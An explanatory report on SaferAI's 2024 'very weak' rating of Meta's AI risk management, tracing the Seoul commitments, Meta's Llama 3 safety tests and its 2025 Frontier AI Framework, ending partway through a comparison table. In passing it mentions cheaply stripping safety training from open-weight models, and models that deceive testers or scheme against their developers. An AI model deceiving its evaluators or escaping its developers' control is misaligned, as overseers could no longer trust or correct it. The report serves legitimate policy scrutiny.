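# SaferAI's October 2024 "very weak" rating of Meta's AI risk management

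## What Meta promised in Seoul and where it stood in October 2024

On 2 October 2024 the French nonprofit SaferAI published ratings of how six AI companies manage severe risks from their models. It rated Meta's risk management "very weak", with a score below 1 out of 5. Meta, which develops the Llama language models, had promised that May to publish a policy on such risks. It had not yet done so, but had until February 2025.

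Meta promised a safety framework, which is a company's published account of how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The usual examples are a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Unlike a statement of principles, a framework commits the company in advance by specifying which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protections each would require, and what it will do if a model acquires one before the protections are ready.

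### How safety frameworks began

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses bioweapons as an example. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need restrictions, monitoring or training reliable enough that no user could get that help. It would also need security strong enough that nobody could steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) and run it without the restrictions. If the developer could not stop misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security was strong enough.

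METR thought that people who disagreed about the danger of AI could still agree on this procedure. If the tests are accurate, development stops when they find a dangerous capability and otherwise continues. METR also hoped that companies would gain experience that regulators could later use. It acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic capabilities was very new, that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, and that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough.

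Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter security and testing at each level (Anthropic, 2023). If its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful ones. The company presented this as an incentive to solve safety problems, because doing so would allow it to train the next model, and it hoped that rivals would compete on the same terms.

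Governments took up the idea within weeks. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies, including Meta, published their safety policies in October 2023 at the Technology Secretary's request, just before an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's recommended practices included "responsible capability scaling", which meant setting risk thresholds beforehand, tying specific protections to each, and being prepared to pause if those protections were missing. Under that heading, Meta (2023) described a decade of responsible-AI research, its care over Llama 2, and its voluntary commitments to the White House, but gave no thresholds or conditions for pausing.

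In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six policies against the government's 42 recommended practices, giving up to two points for each. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%. The review was quick, and the government had released the detailed list on the same day as the companies' answers, so a low score partly reflects what a company happened to mention. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which the reviewers linked to its open release of models.

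### The Seoul commitments

The voluntary promise came at the next summit. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to:

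- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations;
- assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and monitor how close it is to doing so;
- explain how it will find and apply mitigations, meaning measures that lower risk, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights;
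- set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and develop or deploy that model further only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

The last item contains the strongest promise in the text, that the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Signatories also agreed to assign responsibilities and resources internally, report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing their models.

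The commitments leave companies so much room that one could keep its promise to publish and still publish something poor. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The one firm requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm, and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. No outside body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for failure.

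The deadline for publishing a safety framework was "the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in Paris in February 2025. In October 2024, Meta had no framework but had not missed the deadline. The signatories had also affirmed a list of existing best practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. These had no delayed start date, so an outside assessor could already reasonably ask how Meta was doing on them.

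Meta said little in Seoul about what its framework would look like. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke about the release of Llama 3, safety tools for developers who build on it, and "democratizing access", but did not mention thresholds or a framework.

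Most signatories, like Meta, had no detailed safety policy that summer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from August, lists only three of the sixteen as already having one: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI rated those three and three companies without one, Meta, Mistral and xAI. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reports that SaferAI called Anthropic "moderate", OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and the three companies without a policy "very weak". Six companies are too few to prove that lacking a policy caused the low ratings, but it probably contributed.

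A separate panel reached a similar result in December, still before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Meta an F for safety frameworks, the same grade as xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Meta got a D+ for risk assessment, so the panel saw some testing, though no framework. METR had also cited Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 among its evidence that language models of the time gave little more help with bioweapons than a search engine.

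The deadline did lead to more published policies, and METR (2025) counted nine additional ones by March 2025. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral.

### Why open weights matter here

Meta had gone further than most of its large rivals in releasing its leading models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters, modify them and run them on their own machines. Meta calls this "open source", though many people dispute that its Llama models meet the strict definition. Open release changes what a safety framework has to do, because most of the usual protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

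A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten its filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but once the weights are public it can do none of this for copies that others hold. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in *Public Safety* that people with the weights can remove built-in safeguards with far less money and skill than they would need to train a model. It cited research that put the cost of removing the safety training from one version of Llama 2 at under $200, with the model's performance intact.

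In METR's bioweapons example, an open release would defeat both protections, because users could remove the restrictions and anyone could download the weights without having to steal them. A developer of open-weight models therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before release, and the decision to release matters much more than it does for a company that can reverse it. The Seoul commitments did not forbid open release, and their clauses on securing weights cover only unreleased ones. But the promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold also applies to open releases.

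How much danger open weights add was much less certain. NTIA pointed out that users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, although the developers of those models have better means of responding. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people meaningfully more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already find online. It also noted that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The finding about models is now dated, since by December 2025 METR was reporting OpenAI's assessment that some of its models, before mitigations, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. For the Llama models of 2024, though, the argument against openness rested more on the capabilities expected of later models than on any catastrophe the existing ones could cause.

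Meta defends openness partly on safety grounds. In its 2023 answer to the UK government, it argued that thousands of outside contributors find and fix problems faster than one company can. NTIA accepted much of this. It said open weights let academics without models of their own do safety research, let independent auditors test a developer's claims, and let organisations build cyber defences without sending sensitive data to another firm. In a 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", because it spreads the benefits of AI and keeps control away from a small number of companies.

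Zuckerberg has since qualified Meta's practice of releasing open models, but he still argues for it. In July 2025 he cited risks from superintelligence as a reason for caution (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In August 2026 Meta returned to releasing some open-weight models, and Zuckerberg told Axios in an interview that centralisation was a greater worry than "any of the specific risks others are talking about" (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted two critics. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubted that Meta or anyone else could control far more capable systems, and called for a pause. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but objected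 that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's.

The worry about concentrated power is serious, but it doesn't answer the point that a release is irreversible. Irreversibility is a reason to withhold a model only if the model is dangerous enough. Meta conceded in 2023 that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it still had to say which models were inappropriate and how it would recognise one. A company would normally explain this in a safety framework, and in October 2024 Meta had yet to publish its explanation.

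### SaferAI

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, told Chow that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, and to "fill a hole" while governments made no assessments of their own. The point was timely because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI in the state. Campos also hoped the ratings would push companies to improve their internal processes and borrow from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation, which face very different hazards but, in his view, manage them on very similar principles.

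SaferAI campaigned for better risk management as well as measuring it. According to Chow, its main funders were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It belonged to the US AI Safety Consortium, which the White House had set up that February, and had designed its grading to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying of the companies, "We can't let them grade their own homework."

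## How SaferAI reached its "very weak" rating

SaferAI's researchers read what the six companies had published and judged how well each one looked for dangers, decided how much risk to accept, and reduced the rest. They did not test any AI models. TIME magazine at first got this wrong, and later added a correction to Chow's article stating that the researchers had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures but had done no red-teaming of their own. The rating is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous Llama was, since a company with a dangerous model and excellent plans would score well.

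### The scale and the criteria

SaferAI scored each company's risk management from 0 (nonexistent) to 5 (strong), and labeled only scores above 4 "strong". The lower labels seem to follow the same one-point steps, since SaferAI called Meta's score below 1 "very weak" and Anthropic's 2.2 "moderate". That would put "weak" between 1 and 2.

The criteria covered three dimensions. Under risk identification, SaferAI wanted a company to start from dangers researchers already knew about, then look for new ones through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of things to find. The company should then turn its findings into threat scenarios. A usable scenario specifies who the attacker is, which steps the model would help with and how those steps lead to harm, rather than just stating that a model might help with bioweapons. With that detail, someone can estimate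 how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Under the next criterion, risk tolerance and analysis, a company should state the most risk it will accept and translate that into two things its staff can check: a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in the model, and a mitigation objective, which is how good the protections must be once a model reaches that level. For example, a company might require a certain standard of security for a model's weights once the model reaches a given level of biological capability. The company should also explain why the protections would be sufficient and test well enough that no model crosses the threshold unnoticed.

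Under risk mitigation, SaferAI looked for measures that would meet those objectives, such as controls on how people use a model and security to contain it. SaferAI also asked about "assurance properties", meaning features of a model that would justify confidence in its safety when tests no longer could. A company had to offer evidence that its measures would work.

This standard was demanding even for companies with safety frameworks. SaferAI compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with ordinary risk management in other industries and found that all three lacked a defined risk tolerance, a systematic way of identifying risks, and even rough numerical estimates of risk.

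### Why SaferAI wanted a number

SaferAI considered risk tolerance the most important part of its method. It argued that a company that sets a capability threshold has already decided how much risk to accept, whether or not it realises this.

Suppose a company decides that once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it will release the model only with certain filters. Two employees agree that an attack could kill a million people. One thinks that even with the filters there is a 5% chance of such an attack, which comes to 50,000 expected deaths (0.05 × 1,000,000). The other puts the chance at 0.01%, or 100 expected deaths. Both can endorse the company's rule while holding completely different views of what it permits. Even if they agreed on 5%, they could still disagree about whether to accept it, because one of them might think that withholding the model would do just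 as much harm. (The million deaths and the 5% come from SaferAI's own example of such a dispute.)

If the company stated a tolerance of at most 1,000 expected deaths, its filters would have to reduce the chance of the attack to 0.1%. Outsiders could then argue that 1,000 was too many, or that the filters were not good enough to reach 0.1%. Without a stated tolerance, they can see the threshold but have no reasoning to criticise. SaferAI also thought a number would help regulators and let the public compare AI's risks with those it accepts from other industries.

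The argument for disclosure is convincing, but it is less clear how useful the numbers themselves would be. Multiplying probability by severity treats a 5% chance of a million deaths as equal to 50,000 certain deaths, which many people would not accept, so a good risk tolerance should state probability and severity separately. The probabilities would also be largely guesswork. SaferAI acknowledged that there was little public research on how to estimate risk from a model's capabilities, and had started a project to develop a method, beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks. It cited nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of the chance of reactor accidents were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods for outsiders to criticise, and over time both the estimates and the safety measures improved.

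No AI company had published a quantitative risk tolerance in 2024, and the six companies fell furthest short in this area. SaferAI suspected that some of them made such estimates privately but didn't publish them because numbers seemed unserious.

### The scores

Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, well short of "strong". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak". xAI got 0 because, as Campos told Chow, it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos hoped this was temporary and said SaferAI would raise the grade if xAI published something.

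MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), a summary of a later SaferAI statement, gives Meta's 2024 result as 14%. That would be 0.7 out of 5 if SaferAI converted the old score into a percentage. As a rough check, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in that round, which fits the labels the two companies received.

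Meta's lack of a safety framework only partly explains its low score. SaferAI based the 2024 ratings on companies' public documents generally, including research papers and model cards (the technical summaries that developers publish with their models). Semafor describes the round as based on the companies' earlier frameworks, but three of the six had none, and Meta still scored above zero, so it must have earned those points with something else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks and still did not score well. When Meta later published one, its score rose only to 22%, although SaferAI had changed its method by then.

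The lack of a framework probably still lowered Meta's rating a good deal, since a framework would normally have contained its thresholds. But Meta could have stated a risk tolerance in a research paper, and SaferAI could have given it credit for that.

Chow's article includes Campos's reason for xAI's zero but no such explanation for Meta's rating. SaferAI itself criticized every company for lacking a quantitative risk tolerance. The other likely reasons for Meta's rating are inferences from comparing SaferAI's criteria with what Meta had published.

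### What Meta had published

Meta's most substantial evidence was the safety testing it reported with the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which went well beyond the general policy text in its 2023 response to the UK government.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on Llama 3, reports the test closest to SaferAI's concerns, a study of chemical and biological weapons. Meta wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much the model improved people's ability to plan an attack compared with the resources they would otherwise have. Teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific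 papers. Experts then scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection, and chance of success.

Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analyzed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately. It concluded that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks. The design was serious, and giving the model tools and papers made the test harder to pass than using a plain chatbot would have. But Meta's account of the study leaves out the number of teams and their scores, so readers can't check the result. Meta also didn't say how much uplift would have led it to withhold the model, which SaferAI looks for under its second dimension.

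Meta published more detail about its cybersecurity tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) described an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge without a language model and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B, the largest version. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

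That result is less reassuring than it sounds. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that people's success varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone also worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their later results, while meetings may have shortened some people's time with the model. The 22% could be noise or a real benefit to novices. Still, no novice finished either challenge, so the model did not turn beginners into capable attackers within an hour.

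Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. It was good at finding services on a network, but every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk low, but noted that they had not tried more advanced prompting and that attackers might do better by training the model further for this purpose, which its open weights allow.

The main criticism of this testing was that Meta had examined the wrong version of the model. A week after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a group seeking US legislation on AI, argued that Meta appeared to have tested only the version with its safety training intact, even though users could cheaply remove that training. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". A model that refuses to help a test subject plan an attack may look harmless even if it could help once its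 safety training is removed.

The criticism was too broad. In a test of spear-phishing (deceiving a particular person into compromising their own security), Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3 so that safety training would not mask its abilities. Human graders gave the 405B model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, slightly below the 2.90 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The victims were other language models, so the scores were only a rough guide to how real people would respond.

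However, the criticism stands for the biological tests. In the evidence it compiled for its December 2024 index, the Future of Life Institute also noted that Meta's descriptions of its chemical, biological and hacking uplift studies did not mention removing the safeguards. Readers cannot tell from the published account whether Meta removed them. If it didn't, the studies measured the wrong thing for a model with open weights.

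The institute's reviewers also found that Meta had tested for cyber and biological risks before release, but not for whether a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways or scheme against its developers. The institute noted that Meta mentioned working with outside experts only briefly, whereas Anthropic gave the UK's AI Safety Institute and METR access to a model before release. Outside researchers could study Llama once Meta had published the weights, but by then it was too late to influence the decision to publish them.

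Meta had a real mitigation measure in Llama Guard 3, a filter that checks what users ask and how the model answers. In Meta's own tests, it cut violations of the company's safety policies by about 65% on average. But the filter is a separate program that each developer has to install. Wan and colleagues wrote that they expected developers to add such guardrails as a best practice. That is reasonable for a business building a chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the filter out. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, written after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama, made the same complaint about Meta's usage rules. Meta called the military's use unauthorised but had no means of preventing it. Meta did not answer when Transformer asked how it enforced its terms.

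Under SaferAI's criteria, Meta could probably earn some credit for identifying risks and running tests, but very little for deciding in advance what the results would mean or for protections that would still work after an open release.

### Objections to the method

Companies may do more than they publish. Google DeepMind said that SaferAI's 2025 ratings did not reflect all of the company's safety efforts, and the same could have been true of Meta in 2024. SaferAI's critics are right that a score based on public documents measures only what a company is willing to show, but it isn't obvious what an outside assessor should do instead. Giving credit for work that nobody outside can see would mean taking the company's word for it, which is the self-grading that Bengio objected to when he endorsed the ratings. Bengio went too far, though, in hoping that the ratings would help "guarantee the safety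 of the models", because reading documents cannot do that.

Meta also passed up chances to provide more information. Chow's article contains no response from the company. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its own index, partly to collect information they had not made public, Meta only referred it to material already available. Meta also did not respond when TIME asked for comment on the F it received.

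Another objection is that scores like these depend heavily on judgement. SaferAI tried to limit this by defining what each score required, but choosing the criteria still took judgement, and there is no agreed standard of acceptable risk to guide that choice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but says that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that each developer decides for itself what is acceptable.

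The Future of Life Institute's panel, like SaferAI, put Anthropic first. But it placed Meta last overall, with 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, just behind xAI's 0.75, whereas SaferAI had put xAI last. Most of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. The institute also graded how openly companies communicate about AI risk, where xAI did fairly well and Meta got zero, partly because Meta's leaders had repeatedly dismissed concerns about extreme risks. On risk assessment alone, which is closer to SaferAI's subject, Meta scored 1.50 and xAI zero. The agreement between the two groups is somewhat reassuring, but less so because their assessments were not fully independent. Bengio sat on the institute's panel, and the institute cited SaferAI's ratings as related work it had drawn on.

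Standards from nuclear power and aviation may not suit a technology as young as AI. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, accept that AI risk management is a young field but think this is a reason to learn from industries that have already made dangerous technologies safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, took the same approach in a later study of safety frameworks. The comparison works well for habits such as writing down threat scenarios and setting limits before a test, but less well for precise probabilities. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it fails, but the chance that someone misuses a language model depends on people who adapt to its protections. It would have been unreasonable to expect Meta to match a nuclear operator's calculations in 2024, but not to expect it to say which test results would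 stop a release.

SaferAI also did not score internal governance, such as who in a company can block a release and whether anyone independent checks the decision. It reasoned that good governance should improve risk management in all three dimensions, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. That is a fair reason, but a company can write good plans and give nobody the authority to enforce them. SaferAI acknowledged this gap and planned to address it in the next version. The omission probably did not lower Meta's rating, since the Future of Life Institute, which did grade governance and accountability, gave Meta a D-.

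## What Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 committed it to

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Meta (2025) promised to stop developing any model that would make certain catastrophes possible if it could not find a way to reduce the risk. It also promised to withhold any model that brought such a catastrophe significantly closer. But Meta reserved for itself nearly all the judgements on which those promises depend.

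Meta most likely published the framework in February 2025 to meet the Seoul deadline. It cited the Seoul commitments in both the framework and the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), but did not mention SaferAI in either. Meta had made those commitments more than four months before SaferAI published its rating. Seven of the nine policies that METR added to its comparison by March 2025 came from companies that SaferAI had not rated, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

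The technology site DevX interpreted the framework's release as a response to criticism of Meta's open approach to AI. SaferAI's rating was only a small part of that criticism, though it may have had some influence inside the company. The framework lacks the numerical risk tolerance that SaferAI wanted most, so Meta probably did not write it with the rating in mind.

### From outcomes to thresholds

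Most companies start with a model's abilities and ask which would be dangerous. Meta starts with catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause them. An outcome has to meet four criteria to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta can describe how a model would lead to the outcome, and can simulate at least one step on the way.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
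- **Net new:** nobody can already achieve the outcome on that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would come at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

The list has six outcomes. The three in cybersecurity are an automated break-in at a company with excellent defences, the automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them, and widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. The other three are known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons in the hands of people with little or moderate skill, known high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts, and the development of new kinds of high-impact biological weapon by experts. Scams fit the fourth criterion poorly, since their damage builds up gradually and victims can sometimes recover their money,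 so Meta seems to have applied its criteria somewhat flexibly.

For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios and the "enabling capabilities" a model would need to carry them out. In the break-in scenario, a model completes an entire ransom or data-theft operation quickly, or for far less than criminals charge. The enabling capability is professional-level skill at "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Meta tests for these capabilities first. If a model has them, Meta investigates whether the model could carry out the scenario, then assigns it to one of three risk thresholds.

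| Threshold | Test | Access and security | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the type of release | May release the model |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable a whole scenario | Core research team only, with protection against hacking and theft | Withholds the model and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
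| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts, with protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | Stops development until it finds adequate mitigations |

Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes would last longer than ones based on capabilities, because the technology will change faster than the disasters people want to prevent. It also wanted to avoid restricting a model for an ability with many good uses. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

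That is a good reason to start from outcomes, but Meta's method differs less from other companies' than it appears to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets Meta apart because Meta calls its limits risk thresholds, while METR counts Meta's policy among nine with capability thresholds. Both descriptions are fair, because Meta defines the danger by its outcome but tests capabilities to decide whether to look for it. Its list of capabilities will become outdated, as other companies' lists will.

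### A worked example

Suppose Meta is training a model, and an early checkpoint solves hacking challenges about as well as a professional. Staff have already compared the model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', to judge what it should be able to do. They must now decide whether its skill is reliable enough to count as the enabling capability for the break-in scenario. Meta has set no pass rate, so they decide by discussing the evidence.

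If they decide it does count, Meta tests the scenario itself. Testers might give the model the tools an attacker would have and have it attack a simulated company network. The model might get in and find the valuable files but need a person's help to get them out, and it might cut a skilled team's time for the job from ten days to two. That sounds like significant uplift, but Meta has no figure to compare it with. Senior decision-makers approve the final assessment after hearing from experts, who may include outsiders "where appropriate".

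If they agree that the uplift is significant, the model is high risk. Only the core research team can use it, and Meta cannot release it until it has reduced the risk to moderate. Training the model to refuse hacking requests would not be enough for an open-weight release, so Meta might offer it only through its own servers, with filters against misuse. Meta would then assess the risk of that more limited release, and a "leadership team" would approve it or ask for more tests or mitigations.

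If a later checkpoint carried out the whole attack alone and cheaply, and nothing else available could do so, Meta would pause development while it looked for mitigations and checked whether any other barrier would prevent the catastrophe. Its experts might conclude that attackers would still need something the model could not provide, such as a safe way to collect a ransom. Meta would then add that step to its framework as a new threat scenario and reassess the model, whose risk rating could drop from critical to high. In that case, development could resume, but Meta still could not release the model. If there were no further barrier and no adequate mitigation, the rating would remain critical and development would stay stopped.

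Meta's staff make every decision in this example. Meta does not promise to tell the public which threshold a model has reached, or even that it has paused development.

### How demanding the thresholds are

Meta defines a model as "uniquely enabling" a threat scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still qualify if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Taken literally, Meta's definition implies that it would not, so if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would qualify.

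The high threshold should catch such a model, but it may not, because of how Meta measures uplift. It compares people who have the new model with people who have "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Suppose 10% of novice teams can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 40% with the best model already available, and 45% with Meta's new model. The new model raises the success rate by 35 percentage points compared with having no AI, but by only 5 compared with what people already have. Meta could call 5 points insignificant, rate the model moderate and release it. After five more releases like that, from any mixture of companies, 70% of teams would succeed, although no single release had looked significant. (These figures are invented, but the comparison is the one Meta chose.)

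The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It also argues in favor of Meta's approach that considering the added risk keeps restrictions proportionate. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already freely available. The argument is much weaker when the existing model is closed, because its developer can still withdraw it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. If Meta openly released a model as dangerous as a rival's closed one, it would make a reversible danger permanent, even though its test might show no uplift.

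Meta could have avoided the problem by using a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy at the time, which METR quotes, compared a model's help with weapons against "2023-level online resources", so later models did not make the test easier to pass. Other companies also used moving baselines. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken across the industry as a result.

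The Center for AI Policy also objected that the framework treats a model as dangerous only if it has all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. The first round of tests does follow this rule, which is a poor one because a human attacker might supply the one skill the model lacks. But Meta allows for further tests, including uplift studies, when a comparison with similar models suggests they are needed. A model that helped greatly with one important task could then reach the high threshold. The main danger is that Meta would not test such a model closely enough to notice.

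### When Meta would have to stop

A model counts as critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". This condition is reasonable in that the Seoul commitments also concern the risk that remains after mitigation, but Meta can change the context. A model too dangerous to publish might be acceptable on Meta's servers with strict filters, and if not, Meta could limit it to a few trusted partners. Some deployment will nearly always be narrow enough to avoid the critical threshold, so Meta's promise to stop development is much weaker than its promise not to release a model.

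This also creates a gap in security. Filters on Meta's servers might reduce a dangerous model's risk to moderate, but they would do nothing if someone stole the weights. At the moderate threshold, Meta promises no particular level of security and says only that its measures will depend on the release strategy. Oddly, Meta also limits its protections at the critical threshold to what is "commercially practicable", a qualification it does not make at the high threshold, where the danger is lower.

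The rule that lets Meta lower a model's rating from critical to high when it finds another barrier is easier to defend. Each scenario covers only one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, so the catastrophe is not yet possible if attackers still cannot complete another essential part. The rule permits further development but not release, because Meta has promised not to release high-risk models. This matters because the barrier might fall later, perhaps through another company's model, when Meta could no longer recall an open release. However, under this rule Meta rewrites its standard while deciding whether a particular model meets it, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

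Meta is less clear about how benefits affect these decisions. It says it will consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical threshold. That includes high-risk models, which it also says it will not release. The rule against releasing them should probably take priority because it is more specific, but Meta does not say so. Meta argues, fairly, that companies build AI for its benefits and that both benefits and risks are hard to measure. But if benefits could justify releasing a high-risk model, the high-risk threshold would be largely advisory.

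### Who decides, and what Meta left out

Meta did not set numerical tests for either the enabling capabilities or significant uplift. It said the science of evaluation was not robust enough, which was largely true. A precise pass mark on a bad test could be worse than expert judgement. Numerical thresholds are not sufficient either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but found that xAI had not explained what mitigations would follow if a model crossed them.

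Because the framework leaves so much to judgement, it matters who makes the decisions. Meta refers to "a leadership team" and "senior-level decision-makers" but doesn't give their positions or say whether anyone independent of the product teams can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute found the decision-making authority unclear and the trigger for mitigation too high, though it also called the framework relatively comprehensive and noted that only Meta had outcome-based thresholds. Meta could have named the responsible executive without any advance in evaluation science, so it had much less excuse for this omission than for the lack of numbers.

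The framework's largest gap is loss of control, meaning an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. All six of Meta's outcomes involve people misusing a model. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison covered at least one of loss of control, dangerous autonomy and the automation of AI research, but Meta's covered none as a danger in itself. Meta mentions deception by a model only because it could spoil test results, and automated AI research only because it could make a model better at other dangerous tasks. The Center for AI Policy found the omission strange, given that experts expected 2025 to be a big year for AI agents.

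Meta wanted to concentrate on urgent risks rather than "theoretical" ones. Its criteria also favour misuse, because an attack by a person is easier to break into steps and simulate. These reasons don't justify the choice, because a company that waits until it can simulate a new danger may start preparing too late. Meta did say it would hold workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes and could add to its list.

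Meta promised to test models with the tools an attacker might use and to consider how it planned to release them. This improved on its 2024 tests, which critics had faulted for apparently leaving the models' safeguards intact. METR listed Meta among seven companies that had committed to bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing. But Meta's promise covers tools in "the current ecosystem", and people will keep improving their tools long after an open release.

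### How it compares with the Seoul commitments

The text published by the UK and South Korean governments contains eight numbered commitments and the deadline. As written, Meta's framework did best on describing its process and worst on accountability.

| Seoul commitment | What Meta provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Published on 3 February 2025 | Met |
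| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Tests from an early checkpoint, usually repeated near the end of training; outside experts where Meta thinks appropriate | Mostly met |
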